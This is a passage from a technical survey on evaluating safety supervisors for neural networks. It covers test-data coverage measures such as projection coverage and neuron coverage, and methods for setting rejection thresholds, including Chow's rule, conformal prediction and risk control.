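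In object detection, a supervisor that scores a detector's boxes can score only the objects that the detector has boxed. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) points out that AUROC and FPR95 therefore don't show when a detector has missed an unknown object. A system could have a perfect AUROC and still drive into an object it never detected. The benchmark adds measures from open-set detection research that count these missed objects.

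Monitors in robotics add another complication because they evaluate a whole sequence of actions. *ReAP* (2026) compared seven monitors on three real tasks using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failed runs and the share of successful runs that a monitor classifies correctly. One monitor, LogpZO, scored 0.893 when a robot stacked plates but only 0.632 when it picked up cubes. The paper's own monitor scored best or tied for best on all three tasks, but its scores ranged from 0.713 for folding cloth to 0.900 for stacking plates.

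Differences in run length can inflate such results. If failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, a rule that raises an alarm after a fixed time will appear to detect failures. *EgoOddball* (2026) checks how much of monitors' scores comes from elapsed time and compares the monitors over a common observation window. It still treats elapsed time as a legitimate signal, since a monitor in operation can measure it too.

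Mixing easy and hard tasks can have a similar effect. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) scored each agent run using only the difficulty of its task. This score had an AUROC of 0.945 with all tasks pooled, but exactly 0.5 within each task, which is no better than guessing. Similarly, if a detector that uses camera images fails mostly at night, a supervisor that only recognises darkness could have a high AUROC overall but be useless for deciding which night images to trust. Evaluators can check for this by calculating AUROC separately for each condition.

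Results within a single task are more modest. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of robot monitors that keep learning after deployment, reports a within-task AUROC of about 0.75 for its proposed monitor on two sets of tasks. In the agent study, replays of recorded runs showed that stopping a run early was worthwhile only when within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the benchmark and budget. The monitors tested in that study were far below this range.

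## Projection coverage: which conditions the test data must contain

An evaluator can calculate a supervisor's recall at night only if the test data contain night images, including some that the network gets wrong. The same applies to rain, bends and every combination of conditions, but no data set can contain every combination. The earlier example of twenty conditions with three values each has about 3.5 billion possible combinations. Cheng and colleagues proposed projection coverage, which only requires the test data to contain every combination of values for each group of k conditions, where k is a small number such as two or three.

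Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of values, called cells below, so k = 2 gives 1,710 cells to fill. For k = 3, there are 1,140 triples with 27 cells each, or 30,780 cells. The paper gives 10,260, which is too small by a factor of three. A data set needs far fewer images than cells because each image has a value for every condition and so falls into one cell for each of the 190 pairs.

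Covering only combinations of k conditions keeps the test set small, but it can miss failures that require more than k conditions at once. Take three yes/no conditions: night, rain and a partly hidden pedestrian. Four images can fill all 12 pair cells: one with none of the three, one with night and rain, one with night and a hidden pedestrian, and one with rain and a hidden pedestrian. None of them shows a hidden pedestrian on a rainy night, so a test set with full pair coverage can miss a failure that occurs only there. Full triple coverage would require such an image. Choosing k therefore requires an assumption about how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure.

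Engineers relied on the same assumption in combinatorial testing of hardware and software long before neural networks. *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (2018) defines a t-way test set as one that covers all interactions among up to t input parameters. SMIRK's 25 scenarios are a 2-way test set. Cheng and colleagues added weights and constraints to this method.

### Definition and a small example

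Domain experts have to supply three things:

- **Categorization.** This is a list of n conditions. Condition i gives each image d one value C<sub>i</sub>(d) from a finite list, such as 0 for sunny, 1 for cloudy and 2 for rainy.
- **Weights.** Each value j of condition i gets a whole number W<sub>i</sub>(j) for its importance. The product of the weights of a cell's values is the number of images the cell needs. If "night" has weight 3 and "pedestrian" has weight 4, the cell for pedestrians at night needs 12 images.
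- **Constraints.** These exclude combinations that cannot occur, such as driving in the second lane of a road with only one.

For a set Δ of k conditions and one of its cells v, let N<sub>Δ</sub>(v) be the number of images in the cell and w<sub>Δ</sub>(v) the number it needs. Then k-projection coverage is

cov<sub>k</sub> = Σ<sub>Δ</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> min(N<sub>Δ</sub>(v), w<sub>Δ</sub>(v)) / Σ<sub>Δ</sub> Σ<sub>v</sub> w<sub>Δ</sub>(v)

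The sums run over all sets of k conditions and all cells that the constraints allow. Because of the minimum, surplus images in one cell, such as extra photographs of a sunny motorway, can't make up for a shortage in another.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the formula with six data points and three conditions, each with values 0, 1 and 2. Three points have the values (2, 0, 2), two have (1, 1, 1) and one has (0, 2, 0). Every weight is 2, and there are no constraints. The paper works out the cases k = 1 and k = 2, and the last row follows from the same formula.

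| k | Cells | Points needed per cell | Sum of needs | Sum of credits | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| 2 | 27 | 4 | 108 | 18 | 17% |
| 3 | 27 | 8 | 216 | 6 | 3% |

For k = 1, the value 2 of the first condition occurs three times but gets only two credits, the maximum per value. The value 1 gets two credits and the value 0 gets one, for a total of five out of six. The other two conditions also get five each. For k = 2, each pair of conditions has three occupied cells, containing three, two and one points. No cell reaches the four points needed for full credit, so each pair gets one credit per point, or 6 out of 36.

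With every weight set to 1, the same six points would have coverages of 100%, 33% and 11%. A coverage figure therefore means little without k and the weights. Unequal weights can lower coverage further. In another of the paper's examples, with k = 3, the value 2 has weight 3 in the first and third conditions and all other weights are 1. The needs then add up to 75 and the credits to 5, so coverage is 1/15, not 1/13 as printed in the paper.

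### How hard it is to calculate coverage and to complete it

Coverage over complete scenarios (k = n) is hard to calculate exactly, even when the data are easy to count, because the denominator depends on how many scenarios satisfy the constraints. Counting those scenarios is #P-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

With k fixed, the number of cells grows much more slowly than the number of complete scenarios. Going from 20 three-valued conditions to 40 raises the number of pair cells from 1,710 to 7,020 and the number of complete scenarios from 3.5 billion to about 12 billion billion. A computer can count the images in each cell in polynomial time, but if there are constraints, it must also check which cells are possible. For example, if one rule allows fog only at night and another allows low sun only by day, fog with low sun is impossible, although neither rule mentions both.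 Each check is a satisfiability problem, so the worst case can still be slow, but the computer never has to count all scenarios.

Finding the fewest images that complete a data set is easy when k = 1 and there are no constraints. Each new image can cover one missing value from every condition that still has one, so the number of new images needed equals the largest number of missing values in any single condition.

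For k = 3, Cheng and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether one new image can raise coverage by a given amount, even without constraints. Their proof turns 3-SAT, a logic problem, into test data. The task in 3-SAT is to find values that make every clause in a formula true, where a clause looks like "A or not B or C". This example is false only when A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0, so the proof puts an image that fills exactly that cell in the existing test set. The image's other conditions get a third value with weight 0, which earns no credit. A new image that earns a credit in every triple must avoid all the filled cells, so its values make every clause true. A fast way to decide whether such an image exists would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. For pairs, according to a survey that Cheng and colleagues cited, the difficulty of finding a smallest test set was still an open question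 and a published proof was wrong.

### Choosing the next image

NP-hard problems of moderate size are often solvable in practice. Cheng and colleagues pass the search for the next image to a solver for 0-1 integer programs, in which every variable is 0 or 1:

1. For each value of each condition, create a variable x that is 1 if the new image has this value. For each condition, require its x variables to add up to 1, so that the image has exactly one value.
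2. For each cell that still needs images, create a variable y that is 1 if the new image falls into the cell.
3. Link the two with the inequality 0 ≤ (sum of the cell's k x variables) − k·y ≤ k − 1. If all k of them are 1, y = 0 would make the middle term k, which is too large, so y must be 1. If any of them is 0, y = 1 would make the middle term negative, so y must be 0.
4. Add the constraints as further inequalities.
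5. Maximise the sum of the y variables.

An example in the paper has four yes/no conditions, which could stand for night, rain, a bend and an oncoming car. The three existing data points are then a bend by day with an oncoming car, a straight road at night without one, and a straight road at night with one, all in dry weather. They fill 14 of the 24 pair cells. For the empty cell "day and rain", the third step gives 0 ≤ x<sub>day</sub> + x<sub>rain</sub> − 2y ≤ 1. No existing image shows rain, so a rainy one would fill at least three empty cells. A single image can fill at most five, for example by showing a straight road in rain by day with no oncoming car. That would raise coverage from 58% to 79%.

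The solver picks the best image at each step, which doesn't guarantee the smallest complete set. It also counts each unfinished cell once, whatever its weight. Cheng and colleagues suggest instead generating several images at a time and favouring cells with higher weights.

The method was tried on a camera system that detects cars ahead. The six conditions were weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a straight or curved road, one or two lanes, the lane the car is in, whether there is a car ahead, and whether there is an oncoming car. Pairing these conditions gives 70 cells, one for each combination of values from two conditions. Of these, 69 are possible, because a car can't drive in the second lane of a single-lane road. Starting from five images, the solver generated six more scenarios, and a driving simulator produced the images. The 11 images together filled all 69 cells. Any complete set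 needs at least six images, because weather and road shape alone have six cells and each image fills only one of them.

The conditions allow 72 complete scenarios, so at least 61 of them still had no image when pair coverage reached 100%. The example shows that the method works, but not that the added images revealed any errors, because the paper reports no test of a detector on them.

Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), in *nn-dependability-kit*, applied the measure to real photographs with an open-source toolbox. Six photographs from the A9 motorway near Munich varied in lighting, weather, road surface and lane. The categorization also included the curve of the road. The photographs covered 6 of 72 complete scenarios (8%) and 32 of 57 pair cells (56%). For the next image, the tool suggested a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night with the car in the inner lane, which would fill seven more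 cells. All six photographs came from the same place, so more photographs from there could not have added a right-hand bend.

### Test data for a supervisor

Cheng and colleagues designed projection coverage for data used to train or test a network. A supervisor's test set also needs both good and bad network outputs in each cell, because recall can be calculated only from the bad outputs and the false positive rate only from the good ones.

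This example applies the measure to a supervisor, using invented counts. Suppose the operational design domain (ODD) of a pedestrian detector includes day and dusk, in clear weather or rain, but excludes night and fog. The evaluator runs the detector on 797 images and counts its correct and wrong outputs in each cell.

| | Clear | Rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 400 good, 6 bad | 120 good, 11 bad | none |
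| Dusk | 90 good, 14 bad | 12 good, 9 bad | none |
| Night | 30 good, 40 bad | none | 5 good, 60 bad |

If each cell needs 20 images of any kind, coverage of this pair of conditions is 67%. If each cell needs 20 good and 20 bad outputs, coverage is 54% for the good outputs and 44% for the bad ones.

The gaps matter because a very poor supervisor could get a respectable result on these data. One that rejected every night image and accepted everything else would catch 100 of the 140 bad outputs, a recall of 71%, and would reject only 35 of the 657 good ones, a false positive rate of 5.3%. But it would catch no errors by day or at dusk, when the system is meant to operate. A separate requirement for bad outputs in each cell would reveal that the test provides little evidence about those conditions.

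Meeting that requirement takes the most images where the network has the lowest error rate. In clear daylight this detector makes 6 errors in 406 images, so collecting 20 errors would take about 1,350 images. The evaluator also has to recount the errors after every retraining, whereas the number of images in each cell stays the same.

The empty cells also mean that every fog image is a night image, so each one violates two limits of the ODD at once. A supervisor that recognised darkness but not fog would still reject them all. To test each limit separately, the data must include images that violate only that limit, such as fog by day.

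Broad categories can also leave the boundary of the ODD untested. Images from noon and midnight fill the cells for day and night, but they do not show whether the supervisor reacts at the light level where the ODD ends. An evaluator could add two narrow categories, one just inside the limit and one just outside it, and require test data that combines each with the other conditions.

In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the boundaries of box supervisors, using neuron values instead of named conditions. They tested the corners of each box, where every neuron is close to its lowest or highest accepted value. A box for 40 neurons has 2<sup>40</sup> corners, more than a trillion. The training images reach only a few of them, but the supervisor also accepts inputs in the rest.

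The researchers used binary decision diagrams to find corners far from all training data. They took 1,000 such corners for a digit classifier, sampled ten points from each and fed them to the remaining layers of the network. The network assigned high confidence to many of the points. After the researchers retrained those layers to treat all ten digits as equally likely in these corners, the high confidence disappeared and accuracy on the test images was almost unchanged, at 98.84% compared with 98.8%.

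It is harder to know whether real images ever fall into such corners. The team could not compose images that did so from the parts that excited individual neurons, but it found some by altering existing images. One altered "1" fell into a corner, and the network read it as a "4". Corners don't have names such as "fog", so an engineer cannot send a test driver to photograph one. Checking for named conditions reveals different gaps from checking for corners, so a thorough test would do both.

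### Counting neurons instead of conditions

Neuron coverage, the best-known coverage measure for neural networks, is the share of a network's neurons that a test set activates. It needs no list of conditions and is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests execute (*Software Testing for Machine Learning*, 2022). Later variants also check whether tests reach the extremes of each neuron's range.

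Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks*, object that a single neuron usually has little influence on the network's result. They instead apply projection to groups of neurons, checking whether the tests produce every on/off combination of any two or three neurons in a layer. A layer of 256 neurons has 2<sup>256</sup> complete patterns but only 130,560 combinations for pairs. For single neurons (k = 1), the measure checks whether each neuron has been both on and off, which includes ordinary neuron coverage of that layer.

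Neuron coverage can be calculated without labels, but the evidence that it helps find errors is weak. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) surveys 89 papers on coverage-guided testing, along with 19 empirical studies. One of these studies found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and the error rate on natural images. Tests with high coverage had seemed effective mainly because they were generated by methods that search for adversarial images. Other studies found only weak links between coverage and robustness, and no strong link with fairness.

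A related measure, surprise coverage, did better in several comparisons. It compares the neuron values each test input produces with those seen in training, and measures how widely the resulting distances are spread. Some supervisors use a similar distance as an anomaly score. One study favoured a score based on the network's uncertainty over coverage measures for deciding which unlabelled images to examine first, while another found that surprise coverage beat both that score and other coverage measures.

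Projection coverage has an advantage over all of these, because an engineer can see from an empty cell what to photograph. The poor results for neuron coverage don't directly apply to it, since those studies concentrated on measures of the network's internal values. But they undermine the assumption, borrowed from software testing, that more coverage of any kind finds more errors. Experiments would need to test whether more projection coverage does, for example by comparing test sets of equal size but different pair coverage and counting the kinds of error that each reveals.

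### What full coverage can hide

Coverage depends entirely on the experts' list of conditions. If nobody thought of roadworks, a data set without any can have 100% coverage. In the car detection example, adding "roadworks: yes or no" to the six conditions creates 26 new pair cells. If none of the 11 images shows roadworks, they fill only 13 of the new cells, and coverage drops from 100% to 86% (82 of 95 cells). A team under pressure to report a high figure therefore has a reason to keep the list short.

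Comparing the list with recorded driving can reveal some omissions. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and the second is how much of the driving data fits the defined scenario categories. A low value on the second suggests that categories are missing. But a condition that neither the experts nor the recordings include will stay off the list.

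Projection coverage also assumes that the listed conditions are largely independent and that each has a few distinct values. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that the complexity of an ODD calls for more general concepts than the classification trees carmakers often use to divide up possible inputs. Cheng and colleagues note that their categories describe single images and would have to be extended to cover events over time, such as a pedestrian disappearing behind a van and reappearing.

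A full cell can still be a weak test. For example, the only image of a pedestrian in fog may show a tall adult in a yellow coat a few metres away, who is easy to detect. A higher weight requires more images but not more varied ones, so two seconds of one scene, recorded at ten frames a second, would satisfy a weight of 20. Counting separate drives or scenes instead of frames would prevent this. Synthetic images raise a similar problem, because simulated fog fills the same cell as real fog even if it affects the detector differently.

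Coverage is more useful as a guide to reporting results, since it doesn't measure whether the outputs were right. If an evaluator calculates recall and the false positive rate for each cell, low recall or a high false positive rate shows where the supervisor is weak, and an empty cell shows which conditions weren't tested.

### Pairs or all combinations

In its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, the European aviation regulator, EASA, expects applicants to evaluate a trained model "with a coverage of all pairs of ODD parameters". It also expects test data that cover the whole ODD, and separate out-of-distribution test cases. A supervisor's evaluation needs those separate cases too, because pairs of permitted values contain nothing outside the ODD. The guidance describes anticipated ways to comply and does not set weights or a minimum number of examples per pair.

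In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (2026), Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center require at least one example of every possible combination of conditions, not just every pair. They keep the number manageable by removing combinations they consider impossible or harmless.

Their example is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes close. Five variables, divided into intervals, give 55,296,000 combinations. The team fixed the other aircraft's vertical speed and ignored the previous advice given to the pilot, which left 192,000. They then used physical limits to rule out more. For example, if the aircraft will be closest in 10 seconds and their vertical distance can shrink by at most 3,200 feet per minute, it can shrink by about 533 feet before then. A conflict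 means a vertical distance under 100 feet, so it can't occur if the aircraft start more than about 633 feet apart vertically. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 combinations.

Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of these combinations, or 2.62%. Without the physical limits, the data covered 6,455 combinations, so the team considered more than two thirds of the covered combinations irrelevant. This is strong evidence that the size of a data set is a poor guide to its coverage, although the team had not collected the data for this purpose.

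The choice of variables removed 99.7% of the original combinations, far more than the physical limits did, so the result doesn't cover encounters in which the other aircraft climbs or descends. Removing aircraft that are moving apart is also questionable for a system that gives advice, although Stefani and colleagues describe their reduction as conservative. If the pilot is below the other aircraft and descending, a wrong instruction to climb could create danger in an encounter that the reduction excluded as safe.

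Full pair coverage of the three remaining variables would involve at most 11,120 cells. With three variables and a fast simulator, an evaluator can feasibly cover every combination and so doesn't have to assume how many conditions must coincide to cause a failure. Covering every combination soon becomes impossible for camera images with dozens of conditions. For those, an evaluator could require all pairs, plus all triples or larger combinations of the few conditions that are most dangerous together according to the hazard analysis.

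*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other methods for finding gaps, designed for continuous quantities. One draws the smallest convex shape around all the samples, but this misses holes inside the shape. Another places a sphere around every sample, which can give a coverage above 100% if the radius is too large. A third estimates the density of the samples and looks for regions with few of them, which seems to work better when there are many dimensions.

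The same paper distinguishes completeness, meaning that all relevant combinations occur, from representativeness, meaning that they occur about as often as in operation. It measures representativeness for each condition with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ P log(P/Q), where P is the expected share of each value and Q is its share in the data. The divergence is 0 if the shares are equal. The paper proposes rating values below 0.05 as excellent and values of 0.5 or more as a failure, but these limits are rules of thumb, not official requirements.

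The two goals can conflict. Suppose 80% of driving is in dry weather, 15% in rain and 5% in fog, and an evaluator builds a test set with equal numbers of images from each condition to fill every cell. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.49, which is poor on the paper's scale. But a representative set of 1,000 images would contain only about 50 with fog, and perhaps none that combine fog, dusk and a pedestrian.

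Stefani and colleagues check representativeness first and then add examples of missing combinations, repeating both checks as the data change. This works if the original set is so large that the additions barely alter its proportions. Otherwise, an evaluator can keep two sets, one that covers the required combinations of conditions and one that reflects normal operation. The evaluator can use the first to test the supervisor in each condition, including rare ones, and the second to estimate how often it would raise a false alarm in normal use. Estimating that rate from the first set would give the wrong figure if, for example, fog causes more false alarms than dry weather.

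## Choosing the rejection threshold

AUROC summarises how well a score ranks outputs across all thresholds, but a supervisor in operation needs a single threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) describes a CIFAR-10 supervisor based on Mahalanobis distance with an AUROC of 0.848. With one threshold, it caught 97% of the classifier's errors but rejected 45% of its correct outputs. With another, it caught 61% of the errors and rejected 16% of the correct outputs. Both thresholds were applied to the same scores, so the choice between them depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with an unnecessary rejection.

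### Chow's rule

Suppose that accepting a wrong output costs E, rejecting any output costs R, and accepting a correct output costs nothing. If an output is wrong with probability p, accepting it costs pE on average and rejecting it costs R. Rejection is therefore cheaper when pE > R, or

p > R/E

C. K. Chow described this rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). If a rejection has a weight of 1 and an error has a weight of 50, the supervisor should reject every output with an error probability above 2%. The table applies these weights to 10,000 invented outputs.

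| Outputs | Probability of error | Expected errors | Cost if accepted | Cost if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,000 | 0.5% | 45 | 2,250 | 9,000 |
| 800 | 5% | 40 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 200 | 30% | 60 | 3,000 | 200 |

Chow's rule accepts the first group and rejects the other two, for a total cost of 3,250. Accepting everything would cost 7,250, and rejecting everything would cost 10,000.

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. If an overconfident network gives the middle group an error probability of 1% instead of 5%, the supervisor accepts it and the total cost rises to 4,450. If an underconfident network gives the first group 3% instead of 0.5%, the supervisor rejects everything and the total cost is 10,000, more than with no supervisor. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues in which Chow's rule performed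 poorly when the estimated probabilities were significantly wrong.

If accepting a wrong output is 50 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, confidence errors of a few percentage points matter, and they are hard to detect. When outputs near the threshold are wrong 2% of the time, a sample of 100 of them has a 13% chance of containing no wrong outputs. Softmax confidence is also least reliable on unfamiliar inputs.

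The probabilities need to be accurate only around the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rule that accepts outputs with more than an 80% chance of being right, so it doesn't matter whether the chance is 88% or 96%. A score that is not a probability, such as energy, can also work if it ranks outputs by their error probability. Engineers then have to find the score at which this probability reaches R/E.

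That score depends on how common errors are. Suppose half of the outputs in a test set are wrong, including half of those with a particular score. If only 1% of outputs are wrong in operation, and the scores of good and bad outputs are each distributed as they were in the test, only 1% of outputs with that score will be wrong. Under the 2% limit, the supervisor should reject outputs with that score in the test but accept them in operation.

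The costs of errors and rejections can be hard to state, for example when their harms are measured in different units. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* analyses two alternatives: accepting as many outputs as possible while keeping risk below a target, or minimising risk while accepting a required share of outputs. Both lead to a cutoff on the probability of error, as in Chow's rule, but the cutoff can be much higher than the target risk. With a target risk of 1%, the supervisor in the table could accept the first two groups, because only 85 of those 9,800 outputs (0.87%) would be wrong. It would accept 800 outputs with a 5% chance of error because the other 9,000 keep the average down.

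### Accepting 95% of familiar inputs

Researchers often choose the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, which avoids having to weigh the harm of false alarms against that of missed outliers. This method requires no examples of outliers, which are scarce before deployment, and it limits false alarms to about 5% of familiar inputs. At ten images a second, that is still one false alarm every two seconds on average.

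When the threshold is set without outlier data, the share of outliers that the supervisor accepts can vary widely. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) cites results from the OpenOOD benchmark in which such thresholds accepted between 60% and 96% of outliers. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) gives a range of 32% to 91% for CIFAR-10. Both papers call this share the false positive rate. Using a small set of outliers to choose the threshold would not solve the problem, because the rate changes with the kind of outlier.

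Even the false alarm rate can differ from the intended rate if engineers set the threshold on the network's training images. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) chose thresholds on training data to reject 10% of familiar inputs, but the supervisors rejected 19.4% of familiar test inputs because their features had a different spread. Thresholds set on held-out test data gave the intended 10%.

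### Does it help to know the threat?

Dang and colleagues tested how much a threshold depends on the data used to choose it. They used the same three image collections and two network architectures as Guérin and colleagues, and combined these with four scores (softmax confidence, energy, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box) to make 24 supervisors. They tested each supervisor against nine threats, one at a time, again divided equally among new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks. As in the earlier study, the supervisor's task was to reject the network's errors.

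For each threat, the researchers chose thresholds on four different tuning sets:

- familiar images only
- familiar images and the target threat, meaning the one in the final test
- familiar images and the other eight threats
- familiar images, the target threat and the other eight threats

This gave 864 experiments (24 × 9 × 4). The final test always used the same mixture of familiar images and the target threat, with no images from the tuning sets.

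The researchers first chose the threshold that maximised F1 on the tuning set. In 116 of the 864 experiments, the resulting supervisor rejected every image in the final test. F1 can favour rejecting everything when most outputs in the tuning set are wrong. If 80% are wrong, rejecting everything gives an F1 of 0.889, whereas catching 80% of errors and rejecting only 5% of correct outputs gives 0.883.

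Dang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first repeated examples of the rarer group until errors and correct outputs were roughly balanced, then maximised F1. The second maximised the g-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of correct outputs accepted, and is zero when the supervisor rejects everything. Across 216 comparisons for each tuning set, balanced F1 produced stricter supervisors than the g-mean did, catching more errors but also rejecting more correct outputs.

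Supervisors did best when tuned on familiar images and the target threat, and did worse without prior knowledge of that threat. But when the tuning set already contained the other eight threats, adding the target threat made no statistically significant difference, because its images were only a small share of the set.

Dang and colleagues also tested whether examples of other threats help against an unknown one. The examples helped with balanced F1 but did harm with g-mean. The researchers therefore compared the better version of each approach, which was g-mean for familiar images alone and balanced F1 for familiar images plus other threats. Familiar images alone gave better g-mean scores in the final tests (p = 3 × 10<sup>−10</sup>), and F1 scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.2). The researchers recommend using only familiar images and g-mean if the threat is unknown, and adding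 examples of only that threat if it is known.

Familiar images can be enough for tuning the threshold because the network makes errors on them too. A network with 92% accuracy misclassifies about 400 images in half of the 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set. A much more accurate network would make few errors to use for tuning.

The usual 95% rule did worse than either remedy on the balanced measures. It caught fewer errors than g-mean tuning with all four tuning sets, although it also rejected fewer correct outputs.

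These statistical tests show which approach tends to perform better, but not by how much. The CIFAR-10 supervisor from the start of this section gives an idea of how large the difference can be. The researchers chose it because its results varied so widely. The threat was an adversarial attack, and about a quarter of the outputs in the final test were wrong. The last column applies the cost ratio of 1 to 50.

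| Tuning set | Measure maximised | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Cost per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | Balanced F1 | 97.1% | 45.1% | 950 |
| Familiar and target | Balanced F1 | 90.9% | 31.9% | 1,610 |
| Familiar and others | Balanced F1 | 93.7% | 35.1% | 1,290 |
| Familiar only | g-mean | 90.9% | 31.9% | 1,610 |
| Familiar and target | g-mean | 87.9% | 28.7% | 1,960 |
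| Familiar and others | g-mean | 61.3% | 15.7% | 5,150 |

The mixture of other threats included strange-looking images that the network still classified correctly. Because g-mean tuning penalizes rejecting such images, it produced a high threshold that let through 39% of the errors.

The threshold tuned with g-mean on familiar images plus the target threat had the highest F1 and g-mean of the six. But if a miss counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, its total penalty is about twice the penalty of 1,000 for rejecting everything. Errors would normally be rarer than in this test, which would make rejecting everything less attractive. Still, F1 and g-mean both imply a trade-off between misses and false alarms that may be far from the one a safety analyst would choose.

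### Guarantees from calibration data

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate. Engineers choose the limit, α, and collect anomaly scores from n good cases, called calibration data. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold to the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

*Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026) used 19 successful robot runs and a 5% limit on the false alarm rate. The threshold is the score ranked 20 × 0.95 = 19th from the lowest, which is the highest of the 19 scores. If a new successful run is like the others, each of the 20 runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has at most a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

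The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs that engineers might have collected. The rate for the set they did collect has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 10%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) criticises such guarantees because an average does not ensure that a given deployment is safe.

The method also puts no limit on missed failures, because the calibration data contain no failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents calibrating without failures as a practical advantage, since robots can fail in too many ways to collect examples of each. The paper's threshold varies during a task, but the guarantee still covers only false alarms.

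Risk control instead limits the error rate among accepted outputs. It needs calibration data with both correct and wrong outputs. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a maximum risk α and a permitted probability δ that the method fails.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the accepted calibration outputs and the errors among them.
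3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true risk, allowing for the number of thresholds tried.
4. Use the loosest threshold whose bound is at most α. If there is none, reject everything.

Skipping the third step and using the observed error rate can produce a threshold whose true risk is too high. Zhou and Wang tested this on synthetic data with 200 calibration examples and a maximum risk of 5%. The true risk exceeded 5% in 49% to 73% of trials, depending on how common errors were. Searching many thresholds for one that meets the target tends to select those whose observed error rate is low by chance.

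A proper bound requires a lot of data. With 200 candidate thresholds and a δ of 10%, the bound for each candidate may fail with a probability of at most 0.0005. To show that the risk is at most 5%, the supervisor must accept at least 149 calibration outputs without an error, because 0.95<sup>149</sup> is just below 0.0005. For a maximum risk of one in a thousand, even a single threshold fixed in advance would need 2,302 accepted outputs without an error.

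The certified thresholds can also be very strict. In the synthetic test with 10% errors, the supervisor accepted only 0.8% of inputs under the tightest bound with a risk limit of 5%. The shortcut accepted 84.7% but exceeded the limit in 49% of trials. On recordings of faulty machines, where the scores had an AUROC of about 0.65 or less, the certified methods rejected almost everything at risk limits of up to 20%.

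*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) provides separate guarantees for ordinary risk and generalized risk. The guarantee for generalized risk suits a fixed safety budget. With a limit of 0.001 and ten images a second, the expected number of accepted errors is at most 36 an hour. The method can also weight errors by the harm they cause.

### Why an unforeseen threat breaks the guarantee

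These guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration data and the new input is equally likely. Independent samples from one unchanging distribution meet this condition. An unforeseen threat violates it because the threat appears in operation but not in the calibration data. If fog makes 40% of a detector's outputs wrong without raising their anomaly scores, about 40% of the outputs accepted in fog will be wrong, even if the supervisor is certified for a risk of 1%.

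Zhou and Wang measured the effect with six synthetic groups of data that differed in error rates and scores. When calibration and test data came from all six groups, the risk at the certified threshold exceeded the limit in at most 1% of trials. When the calibration data came from three groups and the test data from the other three, the risk exceeded the limit in 9% to 30% of trials. The method permits this in at most 10% of trials.

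In an experiment on detecting AI-generated images, whether the threshold failed depended on which image generators were missing from the calibration data. With a risk limit of 20%, it never failed when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators, but it failed every time when the test included all three. The certificate covers the average over the calibration mixture, so good results on easy groups can offset bad results on hard ones.

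Zhou and Wang also tried setting a threshold for each calibration group and using the strictest. In the synthetic experiment, this reduced failures to between 0% and 7%. But at a risk limit of 10%, the share of accepted inputs fell from 62% to 2%, and the method still has no formal guarantee for unseen groups.

Some methods can correct for a known change in the mix of inputs by weighting the calibration examples. If rain makes up 5% of the calibration data but 50% of operation, each rainy example counts ten times. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) warns that large weights may require more calibration data, because the result then depends on a few examples. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) assumes the weights are given. Weighting cannot correct for conditions that are missing from the calibration data, such as fog in a dataset recorded only in clear weather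 and rain.

### Adjusting the threshold in operation

Vishwakarma and colleagues update the threshold using labels from human experts, who label every rejected input and a small random share of the accepted ones. If the experts check one in five accepted inputs, each outlier they find among those counts as five in the estimated miss rate. The system then chooses the loosest threshold for which this estimate, plus a safety margin, stays below a limit such as 5%.

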